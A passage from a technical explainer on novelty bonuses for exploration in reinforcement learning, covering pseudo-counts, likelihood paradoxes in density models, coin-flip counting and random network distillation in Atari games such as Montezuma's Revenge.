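The Atari models are less crude but have the same kind of limitation. CTS predicts a pixel from its immediate neighbors, and the small PixelCNN predicts it from a 7-by-7-pixel window. Neither directly represents whether the contents of two distant parts of the screen have appeared together before, such as a key in the inventory at the top and the player at a locked door lower down.

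Ali Taïga, Courville and Bellemare (2018), in *Approximate Exploration through State Abstraction*, found a more surprising error. Suppose the model keeps one count for a group of ten similar states and divides the group's probability equally among them. Each state's pseudo-count is then always higher than the group's count, though one might expect it to equal that count or a tenth of it. If the agent has spent 100 of its 1,000 steps in the group, each state has a pseudo-count of 110. If it has spent 900 there, each has a pseudo-count of about 8,200, more than eight times the number of steps the agent has taken.

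This happens because the two equations assume that a visit adds one to the count of a single state. In this model, a visit adds one to the group's count, and each of the ten states gets only a tenth of the increase in probability. When the group already accounts for 90% of all visits, another visit barely raises its share, and the formula turns this tiny change into an enormous count. Ali Taïga and colleagues derive a corrected pseudo-count that equals the group's count exactly, but it requires a second training step for every frame.

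They also show that overestimating counts is more serious than underestimating them, because it makes the bonus too small, which can make exploration fail altogether. In their analysis, a bonus twice as large as it should be quadruples the limit on wasted steps.

Ali Taïga and colleagues tested pseudo-counts in a gridworld of nine rooms, with the reward in the far corner. An agent with exact counts did fairly well in most settings. An agent whose density model spread probability evenly over each room earned more during the first 10,000 steps, but it could fail completely unless many of its actions were random, because the bonus gave it no direction within a room. Using the corrected pseudo-count made no significant difference. In this test, the failures seem to have come from grouping whole rooms together rather than from the inflated counts.

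How coarse the groups should be depends on the task. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) notes that a density model can generalize too much, giving little novelty to states that differ in the rewards they may lead to. It can also generalize too little, which reduces the method to raw counts. Which happens depends on the model's built-in assumptions as well as its capacity, and designers often find those assumptions hard to control. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) adds that a density model does not learn from the task how to generalize.

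That paper also argues that even a perfect density can be a poor guide to exploration. Its example is a problem in which the reward is a weighted sum of an option's features. Suppose there are two features, and the agent has tried the option (1, 0) a hundred times. It has a good estimate of the first weight, so it can predict the reward of (3, 0) fairly accurately without trying it. It has no information about the second weight, which determines the reward of (0, 1). But (3, 0) is farther from (1, 0) than (0, 1) is, so a density model based on distance gives (3, 0) the larger bonus.

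### Simple images and high probabilities

Density models also tend to give simple images a high probability, even when those images look nothing like the training data. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. They measured probability in bits per dimension, the average number of bits needed to encode one color value, where fewer bits mean a higher probability. New CIFAR-10 photographs needed 3.46 bits per color value and the house numbers only 2.39, a difference of about 3,300 bits over the 3,072 color values of an image.

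PixelCNN, when trained on photographs, also gave higher probability to images of house numbers, and averaging five Glow models did not remove this reversal. Images of a single color had the highest probability of all. A model trained on house numbers, however, did not give the photographs higher probability. Nalisnick and colleagues' explanation is that the two collections have similar average colors, but the house numbers vary less around them, so they lie where the density of a model trained on the photographs is high.

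An accurate model can behave this way too. Suppose every color value of an image varies independently around medium gray, following a bell curve. The uniformly gray image then has the highest density, but a random image practically never comes close to it, because some of its 3,072 values are almost always far from gray. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) suggests that this mismatch between where the density is highest and where the samples lie explains the reversal. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) cites earlier work showing that the paradox can arise even with a perfect density estimate.

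Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, tested how an image's simplicity affects the probability a model assigns it. They simplified random noise by averaging it over larger and larger blocks, and its probability rose at each stage. Across twelve collections of images, the correlation between an image's compressed file size and its probability was below −0.9 for models trained on CIFAR-10.

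They corrected for this by subtracting the image's compressed size from the size of the model's encoding, so that an image counts as unfamiliar only if the model's encoding is larger than a general-purpose compressor's. They measured success as the chance that a random unfamiliar image scores as less familiar than a random training image, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The correction raised this figure from 0.083 to 0.950 for Glow and the house numbers. It helped much less for photographs that resemble CIFAR-10 more closely.

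Later work suggests the pattern is more general. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) reports a strong effect of complexity in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. In *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, Lu, Hao and Chen (2026) ranked the CIFAR-10 test images by probability under several types of network and found that most gave a similar order, from simple to complex. When they trained Glow on only the image that the full model had given the lowest probability, the resulting ranking still had a correlation of 0.84 to 0.89 with the original. A correction modeled on the one by Serrà and colleagues left the order mostly intact. Lu and colleagues also report a bias toward simplicity in language models, which give repetitive text a high probability. But the effect seems to depend on the kind of data.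 *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) starts from the observation that it seldom appears in tables of data.

A high probability does not by itself distort a pseudo-count, which depends mainly on the factor by which a training step raises that probability. If the step doubles a frame's probability, the pseudo-count is about 1 whether the probability started at 10^−500 or at 10^−900. The starting probability limits the prediction gain, since no probability can exceed 1, but an image that takes thousands of bits to encode is far from that limit. The results on simple images therefore do not show that pseudo-counts underrate the novelty of simple new frames.

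The change in probability may also be unreliable. After a small step of ordinary gradient descent on a frame, the prediction gain is roughly the learning rate times the squared length of the gradient of the frame's log-probability with respect to the model's weights. Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models*, measured such gradients in trained image models. Within a given layer, unfamiliar images generally had larger gradients than familiar ones, even though their probabilities were often higher, which is encouraging for pseudo-counts. But gradient sizes differed by orders of magnitude between layers, so a few layers dominate the total and can hide the signal from the others.

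Prediction gain is a total of this kind. Ostrovski and colleagues used a training method that rescales each weight's gradient by its recent size, which may reduce the problem. The evidence from Dauncey and colleagues is indirect, because their models had finished training on a fixed set of images, while an agent's density model keeps learning from frames that change with the policy.

Nalisnick and colleagues suspect that density models learn low-level statistics of images instead of their meaning. If so, a new room with the same textures as an old one might have little effect on the model, and the room's pseudo-count would start high. The correction by Serrà and colleagues, which uses a frame's compressed size, cannot help because that size is the same before and after the training step and so cancels out of the prediction gain.

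### Counting with coin flips

*Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris, 2023) estimates visit counts from coin flips instead of the probabilities of frames. Each time the agent visits a state, the program flips a coin and stores the state with a label of +1 or −1. A neural network called the coin-flip network then learns to predict the label from the state. Because the labels are random, its best prediction is the average of the labels the state has received. After one visit that average is +1 or −1, and with more visits it tends to move closer to 0 as the positive and negative labels cancel out.

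Let z be the average of n coin-flip labels, each +1 or −1. Squaring the sum of the labels gives n products of a label with itself, each equal to 1, plus products of different labels, which are zero on average. Dividing by n² shows that the expected value of z² is n/n² = 1/n. The square root of this expected value is the usual count bonus, 1/√n.

For n = 1, z² is always 1. For n = 4, z² is 1 if all four labels agree (probability 1/8), 0.25 if exactly three agree (probability 1/2), and 0 if they split evenly (probability 3/8), so its expected value is 1/8 + 1/8 = 0.25. For n = 100, the expected value is 0.01.

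A single coin would give a poor estimate, since after four visits the bonus is zero in three cases out of eight. Lobel and colleagues therefore flip 20 coins at each visit and average the 20 squares. The last column of the table shows the bonus when this average is one standard deviation below or above its expected value.

| Visits | Expected z² | Bonus | Typical range with 20 coins |
|---|---|---|---|
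| 1 | 1 | 1 | always 1 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.43 to 0.56 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.08 to 0.11 |

Even a network that learned every coin-flip average perfectly would overestimate the novelty of some states by chance. Among 1,000 states with 100 visits each, the highest bonus would be about 0.15, the correct value for a state with 44 visits. Further visits add new coin flips and gradually correct the error.

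This task is practical because any network can learn it by ordinary training on random batches from memory. The outputs do not have to sum to 1 as probabilities do, the model does not have to be learning-positive, and the designer does not have to train on each frame exactly once.

Lobel and colleagues compared the resulting bonuses with true counts in a 42-by-42 gridworld, which the agent saw as an image. After 100,000 steps, the coin-flip bonuses were close to the correct values. The PixelCNN bonuses were on the wrong scale, and states visited once got the same bonus as states visited 25 times, although the correct values are 1 and 0.2. RND followed the counts better than PixelCNN but with much more scatter. The pattern was similar in images of a small taxi game in which the agent moved at random, so differences in the agents' behavior cannot explain it.

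The coin-flip bonus was also tested on harder tasks. In three of these, a simulated robot arm pushes, slides or lifts an object, and each has three levels of difficulty. Coin flips did better than RND in six of the nine versions and equally well in one. They also did better in four of five other tasks, four with a simulated hand and one with a four-legged robot in a maze. The advantage was largest in the maze and in the hardest of the hand tasks, where an agent without a bonus never found any reward.

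The ninth task was Montezuma's Revenge, where agents using coin flips, PixelCNN and RND performed about equally well. When Lobel and colleagues made the game more random, coin flips did better than RND. The result on the standard game is a reason not to judge a novelty estimator by scores alone, because PixelCNN's agent did about as well as the agent with the more accurate coin-flip counts, even though PixelCNN could not tell 1 visit from 25 in the gridworld.

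### Where the coin-flip network misgeneralizes

Lobel and colleagues report that, without a correction, the network's output tends to be close to 0 for a state very different from those in its training data. An output of 0 corresponds to infinitely many visits, so such a state gets almost no bonus when it should get the largest.

Their remedy, from *Randomized Prior Functions*, is to add the output of a second network with fixed random weights, scaled so that its average square is 1. If the trained network outputs 0 for a new state, the sum still gives a bonus of about 1. For familiar states, the trained network learns to cancel the random output. To do this it must imitate a fixed random network, as the predictor in RND does, so it can make the same mistake. If it also cancels the random output on a state the agent has never visited, that state loses its bonus.

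To see how much the random network contributes, Lobel and colleagues replaced all the coin flips with zeros. States the agent had visited more than once then got almost no bonus. States it had visited exactly once split into two clusters, one with high bonuses and one with low. The researchers suspect that the states in the lower cluster were older and that the network had already trained on them. The coin flips are therefore needed to make the bonus decline gradually, while the random network provides its high starting value.

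The coin-flip method can also overcount new combinations of familiar parts. Lobel and colleagues analyze a linear version of the network, without the random addition, whose output is a weighted sum of the state's features. If the agent has visited the states (1, 0) and (0, 1) 100 times each but has never visited (1, 1), the expected squared output for (1, 1) is 1/100 + 1/100 = 0.02. That corresponds to 50 visits and a bonus of 0.14 instead of 1. A density model that treated the two halves of a screen as independent gave a count of 55 in much the same situation. A deep network can learn to distinguish the combination, but training doesn't push it to do so until the agent has visited it.

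A network that generalized too little would fail in the opposite way. If no frame recurs exactly, each frame has only one set of labels. A network large enough to memorize them all would output exactly +1 or −1 for each coin, and every frame would earn the full bonus of 1 forever, as with raw counts. On images, the method works only because the network fails to fit every label and averages over similar frames.

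Forgetting can also make familiar states look new. Lobel and colleagues note that when the memory of past states is small, states with high counts often drop out and later "re-appear as novel to the agent". For Montezuma's Revenge they stored 20 million states and reserved 160 gigabytes of memory, ten times as much as for their other experiments. Performance was slightly worse but still good with 5 million stored states.

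## Random network distillation in Montezuma's Revenge

Random network distillation stores information about the agent's past only in the weights of its predictor. It doesn't need stored coin flips or a probability for each frame. Burda and colleagues tested the method mainly on Montezuma's Revenge, where it set a record in 2018. They noticed trained agents jumping back and forth over a deadly skull. This looks like a policy exploiting errors in its novelty estimator, but they did not measure whether the bonus there was wrong.

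### Computing the bonus

The fixed random target and the predictor that learns to imitate it each turn a game frame into a list of numbers. The bonus for a frame x is the squared distance between the two lists,

‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²,

where f is the target and f̂ the predictor. If the target's output is (0.3, −1.2) and the predictor's is (0.1, −0.7), the bonus is 0.2² + 0.5² = 0.29. After training on this frame and similar ones, the predictor might output (0.28, −1.15), which leaves a bonus of 0.0029.

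Training repeats one cycle 30,000 times. The agent plays 128 steps in each of 128 parallel copies of the game, and the program computes a bonus for every frame the agent reaches. It then updates the policy on the task rewards and bonuses, using a standard algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimization). It also trains the predictor on a random quarter of the same frames. The policy receives the last four frames, but the target and predictor receive only one. A skull rolling left and a skull rolling right therefore earn the same bonus if the two frames look alike.

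The frames must be normalized because the target network is frozen and cannot adapt its weights to the range of its inputs. If the inputs vary too little, the target's outputs barely vary either, and Burda and colleagues warn that they then carry little information about the frame. The predictor could do well by giving almost the same output every time, and new frames would receive almost no novelty reward. To prevent this, Burda and colleagues subtract each pixel's running average, divide by its running standard deviation, and clip the result to between −5 and 5. A random agent plays for a short time before training to supply the first averages. These averages keep changing as the agent reaches new rooms, so the target's output for a given game frame is not strictly constant.

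Dividing by the standard deviation can give very large values to pixels that rarely change, and clipping limits those values. Suppose a pixel is black except in a fraction p of frames, when a bright object covers it. In those frames its normalized value is √((1 − p)/p), however bright the object is. That is 1 for a pixel covered half the time, 3 for one frame in ten, about 32 for one in a thousand and 1,000 for one in a million. Without clipping, a single pixel could outweigh the other 7,055. Clipping gives every pixel covered in fewer than one frame in 26 the same value, 5, when covered. An object in an unusual place still produces a strong input, which helps if the object is new but may mislead if the agent has met it many times in slightly different places.

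The size of the prediction error varies between games and during training, so Burda and colleagues divide each bonus by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the discounted sum of bonuses. If all errors shrink tenfold and the estimate then shrinks by the same factor, the scaled bonuses return to their former size. A policy can therefore keep pursuing differences between errors even when all the errors are tiny.

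The agent estimates its future task rewards and future bonuses separately. The sum of task rewards ends at game over, but the sum of bonuses continues into the next game. The reasoning is that a curious player should risk a tricky jump toward a secret room, since dying only means replaying the game up to that point. In runs with no task reward, agents trained this way found more rooms than agents whose bonus sum also ended at game over.

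### Four sources of prediction error

Burda and colleagues list four reasons why a prediction error can be high, of which only the first is a sign of novelty.

| Source of error | Example | In RND |
|---|---|---|
| Too little training data | A room the agent has entered once | Present, as intended |
| Randomness in the correct answer | The next frame of a TV showing static | Absent, because the frame determines the target's output |
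| Missing information, or a model class that is too limited | One number that has to serve for two rooms | Absent, if the predictor can represent the target exactly |
| Imperfect training | A good set of weights exists, but training does not find it | Present and unwanted |

A designer can address the third source of error by giving the predictor the same architecture as the target, or a more expressive one. Some setting of the predictor's weights then gives the correct output for every frame, which in principle rules out the permanent bonus in the two-room game. But the predictor can still learn slowly or forget, and either can give the agent a bonus for frames it has seen many times.

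Mhammedi and Cohan (2026) caution in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* that RND can still give persistently high scores to random observations. Each screen of static has one correct output, but no screen recurs, so the predictor may never have enough similar examples, and the randomness then has the same effect as a lack of data. OpenAI's announcement of the method, *Reinforcement learning with prediction-based rewards*, lists only the first three sources and overstates the case by calling RND "immune to the noisy-TV problem".

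All four sources make the error too high. The estimator misses novelty only when the error is too low, which happens when the predictor agrees with the target on a frame unlike any it was trained on. Burda and colleagues consider the extreme case as an objection to their method. A sufficiently powerful training algorithm might find a predictor that matches the target on every input, as an exact copy of the target would. The bonus would then disappear everywhere, including in rooms the agent had never entered.

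### A test on handwritten digits

Burda and colleagues answered the objection with an experiment on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. The training data mixed zeros, which stood for states the agent has seen many times, with images of one other digit, which stood for states it has rarely visited. They varied the proportions but kept the total number of images the same. The predictor's error on new images of the other digit fell as the number of training examples of that digit rose. They concluded that standard gradient-based training does not overgeneralize in the way described in the objection.

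The result is evidence against the extreme case, in which the predictor becomes a copy of the target. If that had happened, a predictor trained almost entirely on zeros would have had as low an error on a rare digit as on a common one. But every test image was a handwritten digit in the same format as the training images, and its class was also in the training data. The experiment therefore cannot show whether RND gives a high score to something unlike all its training data, such as a photograph or a blank square. The reported errors are also averages, and an average can fall smoothly while some unfamiliar images score lower than familiar ones.

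The same experiment shows that the predictor does generalize, since it came closer to the target on images it had never seen. *Dealing with Sparse Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes RND as learning visit counts implicitly, on the grounds that the predictor cannot match the target in a state until the agent has visited it, but for the held-out digits, training on similar images was enough.

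In *Mitigating Overgeneralization in RND via Spectral Target Design*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained RND on points arranged in a ring. Some regions outside the ring received high scores, as they should, but the empty middle received low scores that overlapped with those on the ring. The digit test could not have revealed this problem. The result shows that gradient training can overgeneralize in one direction but not in another, which they attribute to how the target and predictor interact.

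### Scores and rooms

Burda and colleagues compared RND with the same learning algorithm given either no bonus or a bonus for errors in predicting the next frame. The second version differed from RND only in the prediction task. Its predictor had to infer the target network's output for the next frame from the current frame and action. The table shows average scores at the end of training.

| Game | RND | No bonus | Next-frame bonus | Average human |
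|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,351 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 2,497 | 400 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |
| Private Eye | 8,666 | 105 | 33 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,282 | 3,387 | 3,246 | 12,327 |
| Venture | 1,859 | 0 | 1,712 | 1,188 |

Before RND, the best score on Montezuma's Revenge without human demonstrations or access to the game's memory was about 3,700. RND agents with no task reward found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level, and one of these runs found 21.

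The agent with the next-frame bonus ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. Burda and colleagues had set the game to sometimes repeat the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. Near a doorway, no model could therefore predict which room the next frame would show, so the error there never disappeared. This is an example of the noisy-TV problem, because the error came from randomness in the game rather than from poor generalization. Since the cause of the high error is known, it is a well-supported case of a policy settling on a lasting bonus.

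RND bonuses fade as the predictor trains, so the policy has to learn to reach them before they disappear. When Burda and colleagues increased the number of parallel games to 1,024, they kept the predictor's batches at their earlier size. This gave the policy more data per update while the bonuses faded at the same rate, and the average score rose to 10,070. OpenAI reports that each agent in these runs found between 20 and 22 rooms. Only one run visited all 24 rooms. It was one of ten in a longer experiment with 32 parallel games, and it passed the first level once and had a best score of 17,500.

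The agent has to save keys to finish the first level, which has four keys and six doors. Each key works only once, and the last room is behind two doors. The agent must therefore leave two easier doors closed, although opening them earns an immediate reward. Burda and colleagues found that the bonus was too small to make the agent try this. RND's weakness with small changes, such as an extra key in the inventory, may have contributed. But even an accurate bonus would have had to outweigh the rewards for the easier doors.

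These scores are a poor measure of the estimator's accuracy. OpenAI reports that seemingly small details of the program determined whether an agent never left the first room or could pass the level. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* tested the RND bonus without the method's other techniques and with a different learning algorithm. Pseudo-counts from the 2016 density model did as well as the newer bonuses, reaching 5,000 points within 200 million frames.

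Scores on the game have since risen far above those of 2018. Mhammedi and Cohan reached an average of 196,312, compared with 43,791 for Go-Explore, an earlier method that also returns to saved positions. Their program plays random actions from saved positions and continues from the one with the highest score, using RND's error to break ties. It then trains a policy to follow the best routes. Exploration failed when they removed the error from the selection, so the error does carry useful information about novelty. But their program never trains a policy on the error as a reward, and it can return to saved positions, which the 2018 agents could not do. The game is still hard for agents that learn by ordinary play. In *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026), none of the agents compared did better than a human player within 200 million frames.

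### Dancing with skulls

Burda and colleagues noticed that their RND agents showed a behavior they call "dancing with skulls". Once an agent has collected all the task rewards it can get reliably, it often repeatedly interacts with things that can kill it. In Montezuma's Revenge, it jumps back and forth over a moving skull, moves between laser gates, and steps on and off disappearing bridges. They saw similar behavior in Pitfall.

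They suggest that the agent does this because dangerous states are hard to reach and therefore rarer in its experience than safe ones. If so, the bonus is correct, and the agent is doing what the designer wanted by seeking out the least familiar states within reach.

A graph of the bonus during one episode gives this some support. The largest spike came when the agent picked up a torch for the first time, and narrow escapes from enemies produced many smaller ones. Burda and colleagues describe these escapes as relatively rare, but the agent had experienced them several times before. An accurate estimator would also give the torch a larger bonus than the escapes. However, the graph covers only one episode, from an agent that was still making progress, and it does not include visit counts.

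Two features of the training also favor the dance, even if every score is correct. The sum of bonuses continues after the agent dies, so it loses little by risking death. Bonuses are also discounted by 0.99 per step, so distant novelty adds little to the total. Suppose the dance earns 0.01 per step, the correct count-based bonus after 10,000 visits. If the bonus stayed at that level, its discounted total would be 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1. The agent would stay with the skull even if a new room 500 steps away offered bonuses worth 10 on arrival, because their discounted value is only 10 × 0.99^500, or about 0.07.

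The main reason to suspect the rival explanation, false novelty, is that the agent keeps repeating the same behavior. If all 128 copies of the agent were dancing and each jumped once every 32 steps, they would make 51,200 jumps in 100 training cycles. An accurate bonus would shrink considerably over that time, but imperfect training could keep the predictor's error high. The predictor may learn frames of the dance more slowly than frames of an empty room, because the skull and the player appear in many combinations and normalization amplifies pixels that they rarely cover.

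### Telling rare frames from overrated ones

Whether a frame is overrated depends on which frames count as the same state. Suppose each jump takes the player through 20 positions and the skull can be in any of 50, which gives 1,000 combinations. If the 51,200 jumps are spread evenly over these, each combination occurs about 1,000 times, so its count-based bonus should be 0.03. The room as a whole is visited 1.6 million times over the same period, so its bonus should be 0.0008. A score of 0.03 is therefore correct if each combination is a separate state, but about forty times too high if the whole room is one state.

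To distinguish the two explanations, a researcher could record the bonus before scaling, the room, and the positions of the player and the skull for every frame during training. They could then compare frames from the dance with safe frames that the agent has visited equally often. If both kinds earn about the same bonus, the dancing frames are just rare. If the dancing frames consistently earn more, they are falsely novel, at least by that way of counting. The researcher should repeat the comparison with coarser and finer counts, since the answer may change.

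Checking the bonus against a formula such as 1/√N would not be enough, because RND has no fixed scale. In the gridworld test by Lobel and colleagues, RND's bonus fell faster than 1/√N in frequently visited states. *Optimistic Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) compared the bonus with 1/N in another small world. The ratio was too high at first, stayed around 1 for millions of steps, and was almost zero by the end. These ratios were averages over batches of data, which can hide a few overrated states.

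Researchers can in principle record where the agent goes. Bellemare and colleagues read the agent's room number from the game's memory at every step and counted the visits to each room. *JAXtari* (2026), a modifiable set of Atari games, has an option that displays the room number and coordinates in Montezuma's Revenge, though researchers would have to hide this display from the estimator. Another option removes all enemies, so researchers could see where the agent settles when there is no skull to jump over.

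Even if RND overrates the novelty of the dancing frames, that error might not cause the dance, since the short horizon could be enough to explain it. A second experiment could test this by replacing RND's score with an exact count of the combinations of player and skull positions and keeping the rest of the training the same. If the agent still danced, generalization error would not be needed to explain the behavior. If it stopped, false novelty in RND's score would become the more likely cause.

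## Which inputs random network distillation misjudges

Mathematical analysis reveals more about which frames RND overrates or underrates than game scores or videos of agents do. For networks with extremely wide layers, researchers have derived a formula for RND's expected error on any input. It predicts low novelty scores for some inputs unlike anything in the training data. Experiments on small artificial datasets and on photographs support several such predictions, but there is little evidence from agents.

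### The wide-network approximation

A trained network's output on an unfamiliar frame depends on millions of weights, and there is usually no formula for it. A formula does exist in the limit where each hidden layer has infinitely many units. The wider a network is, the less each weight has to move to change the output by a given amount, so in the limit the weights barely move and the output changes linearly with them. A training step on frame A then changes the output on frame B by a fraction of the change on A, and this fraction stays the same throughout training.

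The calculation requires two kernels, which are functions that measure how strongly a network's outputs on two inputs are related. The neural tangent kernel, Θ, measures how much training on one input changes the output on another. The second kernel, κ, measures how similar the outputs on two inputs tend to be before training, when the weights are random.

Suppose the predictor trains on frame A only. Let e_A and e_B be its errors on frames A and B before training, that is, the random predictor's output minus the random target's. Training removes e_A completely, and a fraction w = Θ(B,A)/Θ(A,A) of the correction carries over to B. The error left on B is therefore e_B − w·e_A. If an untrained network's outputs have a variance of 1 on each frame and a correlation of c between them, the expected score for B is

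2(1 − 2wc + w²).

| Correction carried over (w) | Correlation before training (c) | Expected score for B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.82 |

The agent has never visited B in any row. In the second row, B's score has still fallen to a fifth of its starting value, because the correction the predictor learned on A is nearly right for B. In the last row, the predictor carries over just as much of the correction, but the networks' outputs on A and B are less alike, so the correction is mostly wrong for B.

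### RND's error as disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble is a group of networks with the same design that train on the same data, starting from different random weights. Training brings their outputs together on the training inputs, but the outputs may differ elsewhere, so the disagreement between them is a common measure of uncertainty. Burda and colleagues suggested in 2018 that RND's error could be seen as such a measure.

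Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, proved an exact version for infinitely wide networks. If X is the set of training inputs, the expected squared error on an input x, for each output of the network, is

2[κ(x,x) − 2w·κ(X,x) + w·κ(X,X)·wᵀ], with w = Θ(x,X)·Θ(X,X)⁻¹.

This extends the two-frame formula to many training frames. The first term, κ(x,x), is the variance of an untrained network's output on x. Each weight in the list w is how much of the correction at one training input carries over to x. The middle term lowers the score when the initial errors on x and on the training inputs are similar, and the last term adds the error that the corrections introduce.

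The expression in brackets is also the variance of an ensemble's outputs on x, whatever the ensemble is learning to predict. The expected RND score is twice this variance because the target and the predictor are both random, but the factor of two doesn't affect exploration if the designer rescales the bonus. RND should therefore miss the novelty of an input whenever networks trained from different starting weights would all produce nearly the same output for it.

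An RND model has one target and one predictor, each with many outputs. Zanger and colleagues showed that in the wide limit these outputs behave like independent networks, even though they share all their hidden layers. Half the average error over K outputs has the same distribution as the variance within an ensemble of K + 1 networks. For a given input, the score's standard deviation is √(2/K) times its expected value. That is 18% of the expected value for 64 outputs and 6% for 512. These chance errors are small compared with the systematic errors that the formula predicts.

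To test the theory on finite networks, Zanger and colleagues trained two-layer networks on 10 random points in three dimensions and compared RND with ensembles on 5,000 other points. The difference shrank sharply as the networks got wider. The test was tiny compared with a video game, but it shows that the result does not require infinite width.

The formula ignores several aspects of real training. A network of ordinary width changes its internal features as it learns, so Θ changes too. Jeong and colleagues argue that fixed features are a natural approximation for RND in particular, because a random target has no structure that would make better features useful to learn. The derivation also assumes that the predictor trains on the whole dataset at once, in infinitely small steps, until it converges.

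Zanger and colleagues assume a fixed dataset, which is the largest limitation of their analysis for exploration. In practice, the policy keeps changing the data, and the predictor may forget older frames. They leave this case as an open problem, so their result describes the estimator but not how the estimator and policy affect each other.

After convergence, the formula also gives zero for every training frame, whether the agent visited it once or a thousand times. When RND's bonus declines gradually with visits, the decline must come from incomplete training, or from training on similar frames, which improves the predictor's output for a frame before it has trained on that frame.

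### A worked derivation for brightness and contrast

Many networks use the ReLU function, which leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. If its input is multiplied by a positive number c, its output is multiplied by c as well. In a network without biases, which are constants added in each layer, the factor passes unchanged from the first layer to the last. The target f and the predictor f̂ therefore satisfy f(cx) = c·f(x) and f̂(cx) = c·f̂(x), and the score is

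‖f̂(cx) − f(cx)‖² = c²‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖².

This holds at any width and at every stage of training, so it does not depend on the wide-network approximation. It has two consequences:

- If the predictor matches the target exactly on a training frame, it also matches it on every brighter or dimmer copy of that frame. Suppose the lights go out in a familiar room and every pixel drops to a tenth of its brightness. The score stays at zero, so RND misses the change.
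- For any other input, the score grows with the square of the scale. A frame that scores 0.2 would score 0.8 with its contrast doubled and 0.05 with it halved. A vivid frame can therefore earn a larger bonus than a fainter one the agent has seen less often.

In practice the predictor never matches the target perfectly. If a familiar frame has a remaining error of 0.01, a copy five times as bright scores 0.25, which could exceed the score of an entirely new but dim frame.

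Yang, Tao and colleagues (2024) derived the same square law for untrained linear networks with normally distributed weights in *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation*. Before the agent has visited anything, the expected bonus is proportional to the sum of the input's squared pixel values.

When a network has biases, its output no longer scales exactly with its input. A unit that computes ReLU(x + 1), for example, gives 2 for x = 1 and 3 for x = 2, where exact scaling would give 4. The predictor can therefore match the target on a frame but not on a dimmed copy of it. As an input shrinks toward zero, its score approaches that of an all-zero input. As it grows large, the biases become negligible and the score again increases roughly with the square of the scale.

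Subtracting the average frame, as Burda and colleagues do, changes which frames count as scaled copies. The zero input is now the average frame instead of a black screen, so multiplying the input by c scales a frame's differences from the average. A uniformly dimmed room is no longer an exact multiple of the original, so RND may score it as novel. But in a network without biases, the average frame now gets a novelty score of zero, even if the agent has never seen it. If the agent divides its time between two rooms, for example, the average frame is a blend of both.

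Clipping limits how much the score can grow. Normalized pixels have an average square of about 1, so a typical frame of 7,056 pixels has a length of about √7,056 = 84. Clipping keeps every pixel between −5 and 5, so no frame can be longer than 5 × 84 = 420. Because the score grows with the square of the length, scale alone can raise it to at most about 25 times its typical value. Clipping also distorts frames whose brightest pixels reach the limit, so they are no longer exact multiples of the original.

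### The hole in the ring

An unvisited input can also score low because visited ones surround it, as in the ring experiment by Jeong and colleagues. They measured each location's distance to the nearest training point and compared the scores in a narrow band around the ring with those in the empty middle. An ideal estimator would score every location near the data below one threshold and every location far from it above a higher one, but in standard RND the two sets of scores overlapped.

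The square law may explain part of this. If the ring is centered on zero, every location off the ring is a scaled copy of a point on it. Without biases, a location at half the ring's radius would have a quarter of the small error left on the ring, and a location at three times the radius would have nine times that error. The score would then be lowest at the center, the part of the hole farthest from any data.

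Jeong and colleagues give a more general explanation in terms of kernels. For a target with many outputs, they derive the bracketed expression above but allow the target and the predictor to have different kernels. The predictor's kernel determines how the predictor combines the target values it has learned into a guess about a new input. The target's kernel determines how much the true value there could differ from that guess. If the target varies so smoothly that the guess is always nearly right, the score falls to nearly zero, however far the input is from the data.

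They then split the target's values on the training inputs into independent patterns. The predictor learns some of these quickly, typically the smooth ones, and others slowly. If λᵢ measures how easily the predictor learns pattern i, the error left in that pattern is

(λ/(λᵢ + λ))² × (the target's variance in pattern i).

Here λ is the strength of a penalty that keeps the predictor from fitting its data perfectly. If λ = 0.1, the predictor removes practically all of the error in an easy pattern with λᵢ = 10 but leaves 83% of the variance in a hard one with λᵢ = 0.01. If 99% of the target's variance is in the easy pattern and the rest is in the hard one, the total error left is 0.8% of the variance. If the variance is split evenly, 41% is left. According to Jeong and colleagues, RND overgeneralizes when the target has too little variation in the patterns that its predictor finds hard.

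Standard RND is likely to miss some novel inputs, because the predictor and target networks usually have the same architecture and therefore similar kernels. The target then varies mostly in ways that the predictor learns easily. Matching the architectures prevents the permanent bonus that arises when the predictor has too little capacity to fit the target, but it makes missed novelty more likely.

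The argument splits only the errors on training inputs into patterns, and it uses a penalty term that standard RND lacks. As λ goes to zero, the formula gives no error in any pattern. The penalty can stand in for stopping training early, but the argument does not prove that the results for visited inputs extend to an unvisited hole. It infers this from the role that the target's kernel plays in both cases.

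### A target with adjustable smoothness

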